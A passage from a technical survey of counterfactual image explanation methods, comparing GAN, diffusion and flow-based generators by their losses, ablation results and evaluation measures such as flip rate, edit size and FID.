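$$\Delta = \log p^{A} - \log p^{B}, \qquad L_{\text{trans}} = D_{\text{KL}}\left(\text{softmax}(\Delta_{\text{student}}) \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\Delta_{\text{teacher}})\right)$$

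$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. A bias that raises "yellow" equally on both images cancels out in $\Delta$, so this loss acts only on the response to the edit.

| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Both answers right | Average on seven standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 77.3 |
| Original images | 60.6% | 79.8 |
| Original and edited images | 59.1% | 79.4 |
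| Both, with the loss on the change | 65.8% | 81.0 |

Adding the edited images alone slightly lowered the scores. The gain came from the loss on the change. The trained model also improved on questions about things the edit hadn't touched, so it had not merely learned to give different answers to the two images in every pair.

The small model beat the far larger DeepSeek-V4.1, which got both answers right in 43.4% of pairs. That comparison favours the small model, because its training pairs came from the same editor and procedure as the test pairs. Its gain on the standard benchmarks is better evidence of a general improvement, but it is only about one point over training on the original images.

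### What keeps the edit small and realistic

In the three-loss recipe, the distance loss and the discriminator train the generator to keep its edits small and realistic. In the newer tests, the size and realism of an edit depend mostly on the wording of the instruction and the quality of the editor, and any check happens after the edit is made.

| Test | Limit on edit size | Check on realism |
|---|---|---|
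| Ding and colleagues, 2025 | Instruction to change one element | Instruction to keep the change physically possible |
| Ding and colleagues, 2026 | Same, plus thresholds inside and outside the outline | Same, plus human review of a sample |
| Zhu and colleagues | One decisive fact changes | Exact rendering, or manual inspection of edited diagrams |
| Sun and colleagues | Instruction to make one local edit | A model scores how well the edit follows the instruction |

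The numerical thresholds are loose. If a bus fills a fifth of the picture, the 2026 check requires changes inside the bus's outline to cover only 2% of the picture, and allows changes outside it to cover up to 24%. An edit could therefore pass after altering an area of background larger than the bus. The check does catch edits that miss the object or redraw the scene, and it agreed with the two human reviewers on 90% and 95% of the 128 edits. It can't show that no smaller edit would have changed the answer. "Minimal" now means that one nameable thing has changed, rather than that the image is the nearest one with a different answer.

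This is arguably a better definition for a human reader. It rules out invisible noise, and repainting a large object doesn't count as a larger edit than repainting a small one. But it no longer shows how close the model was to a different answer.

Realism now depends mostly on the editor, which learned from many images what a plausible result looks like. The editor may still leave traces that a VLM can detect, so comparing an untouched photograph with an edited one mixes the effect of those traces with that of the intended change. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) removes much of this difference by having the image model redraw the unaltered scenes as well, so that both kinds of picture come from the same source. The irrelevant edits in VisualFLIP serve a similar purpose.

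Filtering also introduces bias. Sun and colleagues tell the planner to reject details too small to see clearly, and 42% of their candidates do not reach the final set. Ding and colleagues drop the edits that fail their check. The remaining pairs contain changes that are easy to make with editing models and that verifiers can detect, but Zhu and colleagues found that models fail most often on small changes. Tests built from the remaining pairs therefore probably overestimate how well VLMs perform.

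### Whether a changed answer reveals the reason

The meaning of a changed answer depends on whether the edit also changed the correct answer. If an editor repaints the yellow bus white and the VLM's answer changes to "white", we learn little about how this particular model works, because any competent model would answer the same way.

| | Model's answer changes | Model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
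| Right answer changes | The answer depends on something that the edit altered | The model missed the change or relied on something else |
| Right answer stays the same | The model relies on something irrelevant, or is unstable | The edit found no dependence |

The most informative results are the failures, in the top right and bottom left cells. If the VLM still answers "yellow" for a white bus, the paint did not determine its answer. If it answers "white" after the editor has changed only a watermark, it relies on a shortcut. Pan and colleagues wanted edits that change both the model's answer and a human observer's, so their successes fall in the top left cell. VisualFLIP's main pairs are all in the top row, so only its control edits could expose a shortcut.

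Even a failed test doesn't fully identify the cause. The VLM that kept reporting an oval ball may have inferred it from the players and the pitch, in which case its explanation was false. It may also have misperceived the new ball and accurately reported what it perceived. Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore describe a failed test as behavioural evidence of a gap, and a passed test as finding no inconsistency under the edits tried. *VisualFLIP* likewise makes no claim about internal mechanisms. Work such as *V-SEAM* (2025) combines local image edits with changes to a VLM's attention to trace the effect inside the model.

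Tests based on explanations can also miss features that the explanations leave out. A VLM that relies on both the paint and a watermark, but whose explanation includes only the paint, can pass every test that edits the paint. People will edit the watermark only if they already suspect that it affects the answer. A gradient search could find the watermark even if nobody suspected it, provided its realism loss allowed the edit.

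## Comparisons that change or remove one loss

Unlike the work on VQA models, research on ordinary image classifiers includes several tests that retrain a generator with one loss removed or reweighted. Most of these generators are GANs built between 2019 and 2024, and their images now look dated. Diffusion models have become the usual generators, along with flow models such as *CounterFlow* (2026), which learn to change an image gradually from one class to another. Some of the losses used to train the GANs are still used with the newer models. *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025), for example, trains a diffusion model of brain scans with a weighted cycle loss, which penalises the model when reversing an edit fails to restore the original scan.

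### Reweighting all three losses

The widest set of weights comes from *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* by Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2020), whose generator has a dial. The user sets how far the explained model's probability should move, and the generator tries to produce an image that moves it by that much. The method divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and gives the generator the target bin along with a compressed code of the image. Turning the dial step by step produces a series of faces that look gradually older, for instance. The generator $G$ minimises

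$$\lambda_{\text{disc}} L_{\text{disc}} + \lambda_{\text{pred}} L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\left(\|x - G(x, c_0)\|_1 + \|x - G(x_\delta, c_0)\|_1\right)$$

where $x_\delta$ is the edited image and $c_0$ is the bin of the original. The main part of the prediction loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the requested probability and the actual one. For a two-class model, its gradient on the logit is the difference between the two, so the push fades as the image reaches the requested setting.

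No loss term directly compares the edited image with the original. The last two terms require the generator to return the original when the dial is at zero, and to restore it when the dial turns back. They penalise a change only if the generator can't undo it, however large the change is.

Singla and colleagues normally set the three weights to 1, 1 and 100. For the comparison, they changed one weight at a time and retrained. The classifier being explained labels photographs of celebrities as young or old. They used a face recognition network to check whether each edited image still showed the same person. They also measured the share of edited images that were closer to their own original, in a space of image features, than any other edited image was.

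| Weight changed | FID | Nearest to its original | Same face |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 81.6% | 72.2% |
| Discriminator, 0 | 67.2 | 96.1% | 99.8% |
| Discriminator, 100 | 44.3 | 75.3% | 18.0% |
| Prediction, 0 | 44.9 | 77.2% | 99.4% |
| Prediction, 100 | 71.2 | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| Reconstruction, 0 | 72.2 | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| Reconstruction, 1 | 61.6 | 32.2% | 5.5% |

Without the prediction loss, the images became more realistic and almost every face still matched. A generator that doesn't have to change the model's answer can produce a near-copy of the original. Without the discriminator, the images became less realistic and the faces stayed closer to the originals. A discriminator weight of 100 gave the best FID, but only 18% of the faces still matched. Those images looked more like celebrity photographs in general than like the person in the original, the same problem as with the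 white coach on the motorway.

Removing the reconstruction terms worsened FID and lost every match. Realism and closeness to the original therefore declined together here, although in theory they trade off. The original is a real photograph, so an edit that stays close to it keeps most of its realism, unless the edit is adversarial noise.

The results at the settings in between are less orderly. At prediction weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100, the share of matching faces was 99.4%, 72.2%, 96.8% and 42.2%, and the trade-off doesn't predict the rise from 72.2% to 96.8%. Each setting has only one value, and GAN training varies from run to run, so only the large differences are informative. Age was also the hardest of the six tasks, with the worst FID and the fewest matching faces.

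The comparison includes no flip rates, only a plot of requested against actual probability for the explained model, so it is hard to tell how many flips are lost by making the images more realistic. Its ten settings also cover few of the possible compromises. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) avoids choosing weights between the aims by treating them as separate objectives and optimising them together.

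### Adding the losses one at a time

Khorram and Li (2022), in *Cycle-Consistent Counterfactuals by Latent Transformations*, do report flip rates. Their method, C3LT, keeps an already trained image generator $G$ frozen. An encoder turns the image into a latent code $z$, a small network $g$ moves the code, and $G$ draws the edited image from the result. Another small network, $h$, learns to move the code back:

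$$x' = G(g(z)), \qquad x_{\text{cyc}} = G(h(g(z)))$$

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{dist}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{cyc}} + 0.001\, L_{\text{disc}}$$

The prediction loss is cross-entropy on the new answer. The distance loss combines the L1 distance with terms that favour few, connected changes. The cycle loss compares the restored image and code with the original ones. The discriminator scores both the edited and the restored image.

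Khorram and Li trained C3LT on pairs of similar handwritten digits (3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 6), first with the prediction loss alone and then adding one loss at a time. IM1 is a realism measure based on autoencoders that are each trained on a single class. A low value means the image fits the new class better than the old one.

| Losses | Flip rate | Mean change per pixel | FID | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
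| Prediction | 100% | 0.113 | 40.8 | 0.47 |
| + distance | 99.8% | 0.076 | 33.4 | 0.65 |
| + cycle | 99.8% | 0.069 | 30.0 | 0.78 |
| + discriminator | 99.9% | 0.072 | 22.8 | 0.70 |
| Real digits of the new class | – | – | 8.4 | 0.47 |

The distance loss made the edits a third smaller and barely reduced the number of flips, probably because the frozen generator learned to draw digits and can't easily produce invisible noise. The discriminator improved FID and made the edits slightly larger, the same direction as on the celebrity faces. Staying close to the original went with a better FID, as it did on the faces.

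The prediction loss alone, however, gave the most realistic images by IM1, level with real digits, and the least realistic by FID. It may have turned every image into a typical example of the new class. An autoencoder reconstructs such digits easily, but as a set they lack the variety of real handwriting. A distance loss preserves more of each writer's style, including traces of the old digit. Whether it appears to improve or reduce realism therefore depends on which measure is reported.

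Khorram and Li also ran a standard adversarial attack. It flipped 99.8% of the answers, with a mean change of 0.229 per pixel and an FID of 203. Its edits were three times as large as C3LT's, but this is weak evidence against the idea that noise can flip an answer with the smallest edit. The attack could change any pixel by up to 0.25 and did not minimise the change within that limit, so it used most of the range. An attack that minimised distance would have been a fairer test.

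### How many answers flip without help from the classifier

Khorram and Li compared C3LT with CycleGAN, which learns to translate images from one class into another without using the explained model. CycleGAN's digits flipped the classifier's answer 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.9% for C3LT. The classifier labels 99.4% of test digits correctly, so it nearly always labels a well-drawn 8 as "8". A high flip rate on an accurate classifier is therefore weak evidence that the generator learned anything about that classifier.

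*COIN: Counterfactual inpainting for weakly supervised semantic segmentation for medical images* (Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar result on medical scans. Its method shares only a name with the COIN of Boukhers and colleagues. The generator takes a CT slice that a classifier labels abnormal and edits it until the classifier labels it normal. The difference between the original and edited slices marks the suspected tumour.

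The generator is trained with four losses. One comes from a discriminator, and another pushes the probability of "abnormal" to zero. A self-consistency loss measures the image's L1 distance from the original after one edit and after a second edit applied to the result. A total variation loss penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in the map of changes, so that the changes form solid patches.

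The researchers added artificial blobs to scans of healthy kidneys, so they knew where a correct edit should go, and then set each weight to zero in turn. Overlap here is the area that the edit and the blob share, divided by the area that either covers.

| Loss removed | Flip rate | FID | Overlap with the blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 0.0029 | 0.646 |
| Prediction | 64.2% | 0.0032 | 0.424 |
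| Total variation | 99.7% | 0.0178 | 0.427 |

Without any prediction loss, 64.2% of the edits still flipped the model's answer, even though a flip counted only if the probability moved by more than 0.8. The paper doesn't explain this. If the discriminator was trained mostly on clean kidneys, removing a blob would make a scan look more real and also flip the answer. Dropping the total variation loss left the flip rate unchanged but reduced the overlap by a third, so edits can be badly placed even when the flip rate is perfect. Dropping the self-consistency loss, which acts as the distance loss here, improved FID to 0.0024. That differs from the results on faces and digits, though the change is tiny.

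StylEx, the system in *Explaining in Style* (2021), shows when a generator does need the classifier. It builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that draws an image from a long list of numbers called style coordinates, many of which control one visible property each. Training minimises an unweighted sum:

$$L_{\text{disc}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + D_{\text{KL}}\left(C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the network's reconstruction of the image $x$, $C$ is the explained classifier and $L_{\text{reg}}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 penalty. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ combines L1, LPIPS and a distance between latent codes. The classifier loss asks for the same answer on the reconstruction as on the original, so training never rewards a flip, and the usual conflict between a flip and a small edit doesn't arise at this stage. Flips come from a search afterwards:

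1. The program changes every style coordinate, up and down, on a set of images that don't belong to the target class, and records the average rise in that class's logit.
2. It keeps the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise.
3. It sets aside the images on which this change had a large effect, and repeats the procedure on the rest.

To explain a single image, the program can then change these coordinates one after another until the model's answer flips. Edit size is the number of coordinates changed. The table shows for how many of 1,000 images the answer flipped after at most ten coordinate changes. The last column shows results for an earlier method, which picks coordinates by comparing their values between labelled groups of images.

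| Classifier | Trained with the classifier, new search | Standard StyleGAN2, new search | Standard StyleGAN2, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cat or dog | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

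On faces, the search accounts for nearly all of the effect. On retinas, the standard network generated only healthy eyes, so no coordinate could add or remove the disease. The classifier seems to matter most when the decisive detail is small and a generator can produce convincing images without that detail. However, this comparison removes both the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input to the generator.

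In the cat and dog results, editing ten coordinates flipped only a quarter of the answers, while editing forty flipped 94%. After seeing two animated examples of what a single coordinate changed, people correctly picked which of two further animations showed the same change 92% to 98% of the time (guessing would give 50%). For coordinates from the earlier method, they were right 65% to 91% of the time.

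Nemirovsky and colleagues dropped the prediction loss on purpose, for classifiers whose gradients are unavailable. In this version of CounteRGAN, the discriminator counts each real image $x_i$ in proportion to the classifier's probability $C_t(x_i)$ for the target class:

$$\frac{\sum_i C_t(x_i) \log D(x_i)}{\sum_i C_t(x_i)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\left(1 - D(x_i + G(x_i))\right)$$

The method also penalizes the size of the edit. The paper proves that without this penalty, the edited images follow a distribution proportional to $C_t(x)\, p_{\text{data}}(x)$, so they look like real images that the classifier already assigns to the target class. On handwritten digits, this version raised the target's probability by 0.85 on average, compared with 0.80 with a prediction loss.

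Adding adversarial noise doesn't improve this objective, because training never runs the classifier on edited images. For the same reason, two classifiers that give the same scores to all the training images lead to the same counterfactuals, even if one of them would respond to a watermark absent from those images.

In Zhao's generator, FRACE, flips can also come from a second classifier. FRACE adapts StarGAN, a GAN that translates between many classes with one network. It keeps StarGAN's own classifier, which is trained on the true labels alongside the discriminator, and adds the explained model as another. Both reward the generator for producing an image of the new class. *GANMEX* (2020) replaces StarGAN's classifier with the explained model, which makes the source of a flip easier to identify.

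Zhao tested FRACE on digits, letters and ten similar Chinese characters. He published example images and speeds, but no flip rates, distances or comparison with a version that leaves out one loss. He reports seeing no adversarial examples, though he gives no count, and suggests that the discriminator prevents them. He also says the method did worse on bird species.

### Swapping the classifier instead of the loss

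A better way to check whether an edit explains a particular model is to change the model and see whether the edit changes too. Khorram and Li trained a digit classifier that never saw a 9. When C3LT tried to turn a 4 into a 9 for this classifier, the results were unreadable, while its edits from 4 to 1 still looked like ordinary 1s. CycleGAN would have drawn a normal 9 whether or not the classifier had seen one. The comparison uses a few pictures, but it distinguishes the two methods far more clearly than their flip rates do.

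In a similar test, Singla and colleagues trained two smile classifiers, one on photographs in which everyone who smiled was male and the other on balanced photographs. When the generator removed a smile, the apparent gender changed, according to a separate classifier, in 35% of the images for the biased model and 8% for the unbiased one. When it added a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%. Part of this difference could come from the generator, since a GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias, as the paper notes.

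People mostly missed the effect. For the biased classifier, the majority of eight annotators chose "smile and gender" over "smile" in only 12.5% of 200 cases. The paper still reports 93.75% accuracy across both classifiers because it counts "smile" as the correct answer even for the biased one.

### Adding a change or redrawing the image

A generator can output a whole new image or a residual to add to the original. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) allows either. *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) trains a CycleGAN to produce a map of changes to add. Nemirovsky and colleagues compared the two forms by having each method turn all 10,000 test digits into a 4. They measured realism by an autoencoder's error in rebuilding the image, where a lower error is better.

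| Method | Rise in probability of "4" | L1 distance | Autoencoder error | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 0.83 | 20.6 | 4.56 | 4.13 s |
| Search guided by typical examples | 0.43 | 54.2 | 4.58 | 5.36 s |
| GAN that redraws the image | 0.69 | 152.0 | 4.50 | 0.013 s |
| GAN that adds a residual | 0.80 | 79.5 | 3.95 | 0.013 s |
| Unedited test images | – | – | 3.89 | – |

About a tenth of the digits were already 4s, so the largest possible average rise is roughly 0.9. The residual version was better than the redrawing GAN on every quality measure and nearly halved the size of the edit. Because of mode collapse, the redrawing GAN drew almost the same 4 every time. Some of the residual version's gain may come from the penalty on edit size, which the paper describes only for that version. Gradient search made by far the smallest edits and changed the model's answer at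 least as well, but its images looked like adversarial examples.

When the classifier's gradients were unavailable, the search guided by typical examples got a realism error of 3.58, better than real digits, and the residual GAN got 4.37. These scores need some caution because a measure that ranks edited digits above real ones probably favors smooth or simple images. The residual GAN also doesn't always outperform the ordinary GAN. On court records about reoffending, which are not images, it raised the target probability by 0.07, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary GAN, though its edits were much smaller.

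Shvetsov and colleagues tested the same choice on the CT scans at two stages of development. The most important difference between the stages is in the skip connections, which pass fine detail from the input straight to the generator's later layers.

| Generator | Flip rate | FID | Overlap with the blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws, no skip connections | 99.2% | 1.619 | 0.020 |
| Adds a change, no skip connections | 93.4% | 0.550 | 0.086 |
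| Redraws, four skip connections | 99.8% | 0.047 | 0.445 |
| Adds a change, four skip connections | 99.6% | 0.049 | 0.528 |

Without skip connections, having the generator produce a residual to add to the input image, instead of a whole new image, cut FID by two thirds but lowered the flip rate by six points. With skip connections, the two methods produced equally realistic images. Skip connections and residuals both spare the generator from rebuilding the kidney from a compressed code, so once one is used, adding the other does little more for realism. The residual still helped put the edit in the right place. The largest later gain came from training the generator only to remove abnormalities, not add them, which raised the overlap from 0.528 to 0.646.

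On real kidney tumours, the final method reached an overlap of 0.432. The skip-connected redrawing generator, modelled on the work of Singla and colleagues, reached 0.352, and three heat-map methods reached about 0.29. The comparison with heat maps somewhat favours the generators, because only the generators' outputs went through a clean-up step that kept the largest connected patch.

### Why the scores cannot be put in one ranking

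The systems share a family of losses but almost no measurements.

| System | Images | Flip | Edit size | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | Faces, chest X-rays | Plot of requested and actual probability | Face matching, feature distance | FID |
| CounteRGAN | Digits | Average rise in probability | Total L1 | Autoencoder error |
| FRACE | Digits, letters, Chinese characters | Not measured | Not measured | Example images |
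| StylEx | Faces, animals, leaves, retinas | Share flipped | Number of style coordinates | Example images |
| C3LT | Digits, clothing | Share flipped | Mean L1 per pixel | FID and three other measures |
| CT inpainting | Kidney scans | Share that moved by more than 0.8 | Overlap with the abnormality | FID |

Edit sizes from CounteRGAN and C3LT aren't directly comparable even in the same units. CounteRGAN's total L1 distance of 79.5 over a digit's 784 pixels is 0.101 per pixel, against 0.072 for C3LT. But CounteRGAN had to turn every digit into a 4, including 0s and 8s, while C3LT used pairs of digits chosen for their similarity, which need smaller edits. FID scores aren't directly comparable across datasets either. They range from 0.0024 to 1.6 on the CT scans and from 44 to 72 on the celebrity faces, a gap too large to reflect image quality alone.

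The papers report contradictory speeds. In Zhao's test, the gradient search CEM processed 63 images per second, and an older method that looks for patches to swap between two images processed 6. Khorram and Li timed the same two methods and measured 68 seconds per image for CEM and 0.03 seconds for the patch search. Their results reverse the order and make CEM about 4,300 times slower than in Zhao's test. Different graphics cards can't account for a difference that large, though different search settings might.

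Nemirovsky and colleagues overstate how much faster their generator is than gradient search. They report that processing all 10,000 digits takes the generator 45 seconds and gradient search 4,129,570 seconds, a difference of five orders of magnitude. But at 4.13 seconds per search, gradient search would take about 41,300 seconds, which makes the generator roughly 900 times faster.

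## Newer generators compared: diffusion and flow models

Most of the GANs in the previous section need retraining for each classifier. A diffusion model learns only what real images look like, so researchers can steer an existing one with the gradient of the classifier they want to explain, without retraining it. Several groups have also tested these diffusion methods on the same face photographs, which allows a closer comparison than the GAN papers did.

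### Denoising in place of a discriminator

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes a real image $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the image disappears into the noise. A network learns to reverse this process, so it can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes each reverse step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution, so the network only has to output the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

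To edit a photograph, the program adds noise up to an intermediate step $\tau$, then removes it while shifting every step against the gradient of a loss $L$:

$$z_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(z_t) - \Sigma(z_t)\, \nabla L,\; \Sigma(z_t)\right)$$

Oueslati and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what each part contributes when the aim is an image of class $y$:

$$\nabla \log p(z \mid y) = \nabla \log p(z) + \nabla \log p(y \mid z)$$

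The denoiser supplies the first term on the right, which points towards images that are more probable in the training data. The classifier supplies the second. In the three-loss recipe, the discriminator's gradient serves the same purpose as the first term, but the discriminator has to be trained continually as the generator changes, while the denoiser stays fixed.

Noise also wipes out invisible edits. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and the noisy picture is 60% image and 40% noise. A pattern that changes each pixel by one grey level then has a strength of about 0.005, and the noise is about 85 times as strong. The denoiser has learned only what real photographs look like, so it is unlikely to restore the pattern. This protection weakens towards the end of denoising, when little noise is left to cover what the classifier's gradient adds.

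Three settings control the trade-off. The guidance strength, which multiplies the classifier's gradient, sets how hard the method pushes towards a different answer. A distance weight pulls the image back towards the original. The starting noise level determines how much of the original survives. Light noise hides only fine texture, so the denoiser can redraw skin but not the shape of a mouth. Heavier noise also hides shapes, so the denoiser has to invent them, including background shapes that should have stayed the same.

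In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this by varying the share of noise while adding or removing smiles in celebrity photographs from the CelebA-HQ dataset. Face similarity compares the features a face recognition network computes for the original and the edit, with 1 for a perfect match. The attribute count comes from a separate classifier of traits such as hair colour.

| Share of noise | Flip rate | Face similarity | Attributes changed | FID |
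|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.3% | 0.87 | 3.16 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 1.78 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.87 | 2.20 | 12.6 |

From 0.4 upwards, more noise loses more of the original image, as expected. The edits in the first row changed the most attributes, which is harder to explain because light noise should keep the face intact. Perhaps the method keeps editing for longer when the model's answer doesn't change, and light noise removes less of what each step adds.

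### Giving the classifier a clean picture

Guidance poses a problem that GANs did not have, because the classifier being explained was trained on clean photographs and its gradient on a noisy image is unreliable. Ordinary guided diffusion uses a classifier trained on noisy images, but using one here would explain that classifier instead of the original.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced diffusion models to this field with a method called DiME. It starts at step 60 of 200. At every step it runs the denoiser all the way to a clean image $x_t$, and computes the loss there:

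$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(x_t) + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(x_t, x)$$

The perceptual loss $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares network features, much as LPIPS does, and DiME adds a weak L1 penalty. Backpropagating through the whole denoising run would take too much memory, so Jeanneret and colleagues treat $x_t$ and $z_t$ as if the noising formula linked them directly. They then only need to divide the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$.

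DiME fixes $\lambda_p$ at 30 and tries 8, 10 and 15 in turn for $\lambda_c$ until the answer changes. Like the search by Wachter and colleagues, it raises a weight for difficult images. This takes a lot of compute, because each attempt has sixty steps with a fresh denoising run at each, or about 1,800 passes through the network, and a difficult image may need three attempts.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) presents FastDiME, which replaces each inner run with a single estimate from the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$:

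$$\hat{x} = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

FastDiME's computation time grows in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. But its estimate of the clean image is in effect an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, so it is blurry when the noise is heavy. FastDiME also restricts its edits with a mask computed from the pixel differences between the current estimate and the original.

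*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the one-step estimate but builds the mask from the classifier's gradient and recomputes the mask at every step. The mask covers the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients for smiles, and 10% for most other tasks. The paper's heat maps show that masks based on pixel differences restrict the edit barely more than using no mask. A fixed mask restricts the edit more, but can't adapt when the mouth changes shape.

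MaskDiME applies a second, smaller mask to the clean image. When the two masks were the same, the classifier's gradient weakened as the image approached the new class, and the distance terms dominated. The smaller mask keeps half of the selected pixels, or a quarter on CelebA-HQ, and restores the original everywhere else before the image is passed to the classifier.

ACE, from Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, turns the procedure around. It runs an adversarial attack on the photograph and puts the denoiser between the attack and the classifier:

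$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{class}}\left(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\right) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x)$$

The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to $x'$ and then removes it, using 5 of 50 steps on the smaller face photographs. A pattern that the filter erases never reaches the classifier, so adding it does not help the attack. Unlike DiME, ACE backpropagates through the denoiser, which is feasible only because the filter uses so few steps.

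Denoising can also change a person's hairstyle while the attack changes the smile. ACE therefore has a second stage that marks the regions where the edited image differs most from the original. It then repeats the denoising, pasting the original back in outside those regions at every step to avoid a visible seam.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE, 2022) uses a second, adversarially trained classifier alongside the one being explained. If the two classifiers' gradients point in very different directions, DVCE projects the robust classifier's gradient onto a cone around the explained classifier's gradient. Luu and colleagues ran DVCE with a cone of 30 degrees. At the edge of that cone, a step of length 1 has a component of 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and a component of 0.5 at right angles to it, which comes from the robust classifier. Much of the larger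 component is probably faint noise that denoising removes, so the visible change may come mainly from the robust classifier. Luu and colleagues object that such additional classifiers can obscure what the explained model has learned.

### FiRe, step by step

DiME and its successors go through the noise levels once, from heavy to light. Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes edits hard to control, because they spread too far at the start and can change too little at the end. FiRe stays at one noise level and improves the same noisy picture repeatedly. It uses a network called Pixel Mean Flow, which predicts a clean image from a noisy one in a single pass. According to the paper, this prediction is more accurate than FastDiME's estimate.

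1. FiRe mixes the original with noise in the proportion 60 to 40 and keeps this noisy picture for reference.
2. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the target class's logit, averaged over 20 slightly perturbed copies of the current clean image. It keeps the top few percent of pixels, discards all but the largest connected patch and widens that patch a little.
3. It makes two masks. The hard mask is the union of this patch and all earlier ones. The soft mask is the current patch alone, with a blurred edge.
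4. It computes a weighted sum of a classification loss, a perceptual loss and a penalty on local artefacts, and carries the gradient back to the noisy picture.
5. It changes the noisy picture inside the hard mask and resets everything outside to the reference from step 1.
6. The network predicts a clean image. FiRe uses it inside the soft mask and the original photograph outside.
7. If the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 85%, FiRe stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2, for at most 15 updates.

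The hard mask preserves earlier edits, such as a half-formed smile, that could otherwise disappear when the next heat map highlights a different area. The soft mask limits what becomes visible.

The strength of update $k$, counting from zero, is

$$\eta_k = \eta \cdot \frac{k}{14} \cdot \max\left(\frac{0.85 - p_t}{0.85},\; 0\right)$$

except for the first, which has a strength of $0.3\eta$. Halfway through, at $k = 7$, the strength is $0.44\eta$ if the target's probability $p_t$ is 10%, and $0.15\eta$ if it is 60%. FiRe also rescales the gradient to a standard size, so this formula alone sets the length of the step. That avoids the weak early push of the margin on probabilities.

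FiRe's guidance weakens as the model's answer gets close to changing, but continues some way past that point, which is a probability of 50% when there are two classes. Over 99% of FiRe's successful edits finish within ten updates.

### Flip and closeness as competing experts

C-VCE, the method of Oueslati and colleagues, treats the trade-off as a product of two probability distributions, which the paper calls experts. One favours pictures with the requested content, and the other favours pictures near the original. Their product is high only where both are high. Multiplying probabilities means adding the gradients of their logarithms, so the combined direction is

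$$s(z_t, c) - \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x}{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}$$

where $s$ is the direction towards realistic pictures with content $c$. The second term is the gradient of a squared distance, so this is still a weighted sum, but the noise schedule now sets the distance weight. The pull per unit of distance is 2 when $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.99. By the last steps it would drag every picture back to the original.

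The paper solves this with a mask derived from a classifier's gradient. Only the first expert acts inside the mask, and only the second acts outside it. This works, but the two experts no longer compete, because no pixel is subject to both. How close the image stays to the original inside the mask then depends on the starting noise level and on how much of the image the mask covers.

C-VCE also produces flips differently, because the user changes a named concept, such as "smiling", in the denoiser layer that predicts these concepts. A separate classifier is then used to check whether the answer flipped. Like the CycleGAN flips in the previous section, these mostly show that the generator can draw a convincing smile.

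Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works in latent space. On smiles, C-VCE's edits were 31% smaller in L1 (0.0156 against 0.0227), but it flipped slightly fewer answers (97.9% against 99.8%). A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's images and 3.8% of DVCE's. When they increased DVCE's guidance until every answer flipped, its realism score became more than twice as bad, and white patches appeared on the faces.

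A second test involved adding beards to photographs of women, a combination that is very rare in the data. The latent version of DVCE flipped the classifier's answer 74.8% of the time by adding facial hair. C-VCE flipped it 1.3% of the time and mostly left the face unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues describe C-VCE's behavior as respecting the correlations in the data. However, a user would learn almost nothing from C-VCE about how a classifier treats bearded women, which is the same problem as with the rare watermark in the theory section.

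### Following a flow from one class to another

Flow matching trains a network to move pictures along a path. Take a starting point $x_0$ and an end point $x_1$, and mark a position on the straight line between them:

$$x_t = (1 - t)\, x_0 + t\, x_1, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1$$

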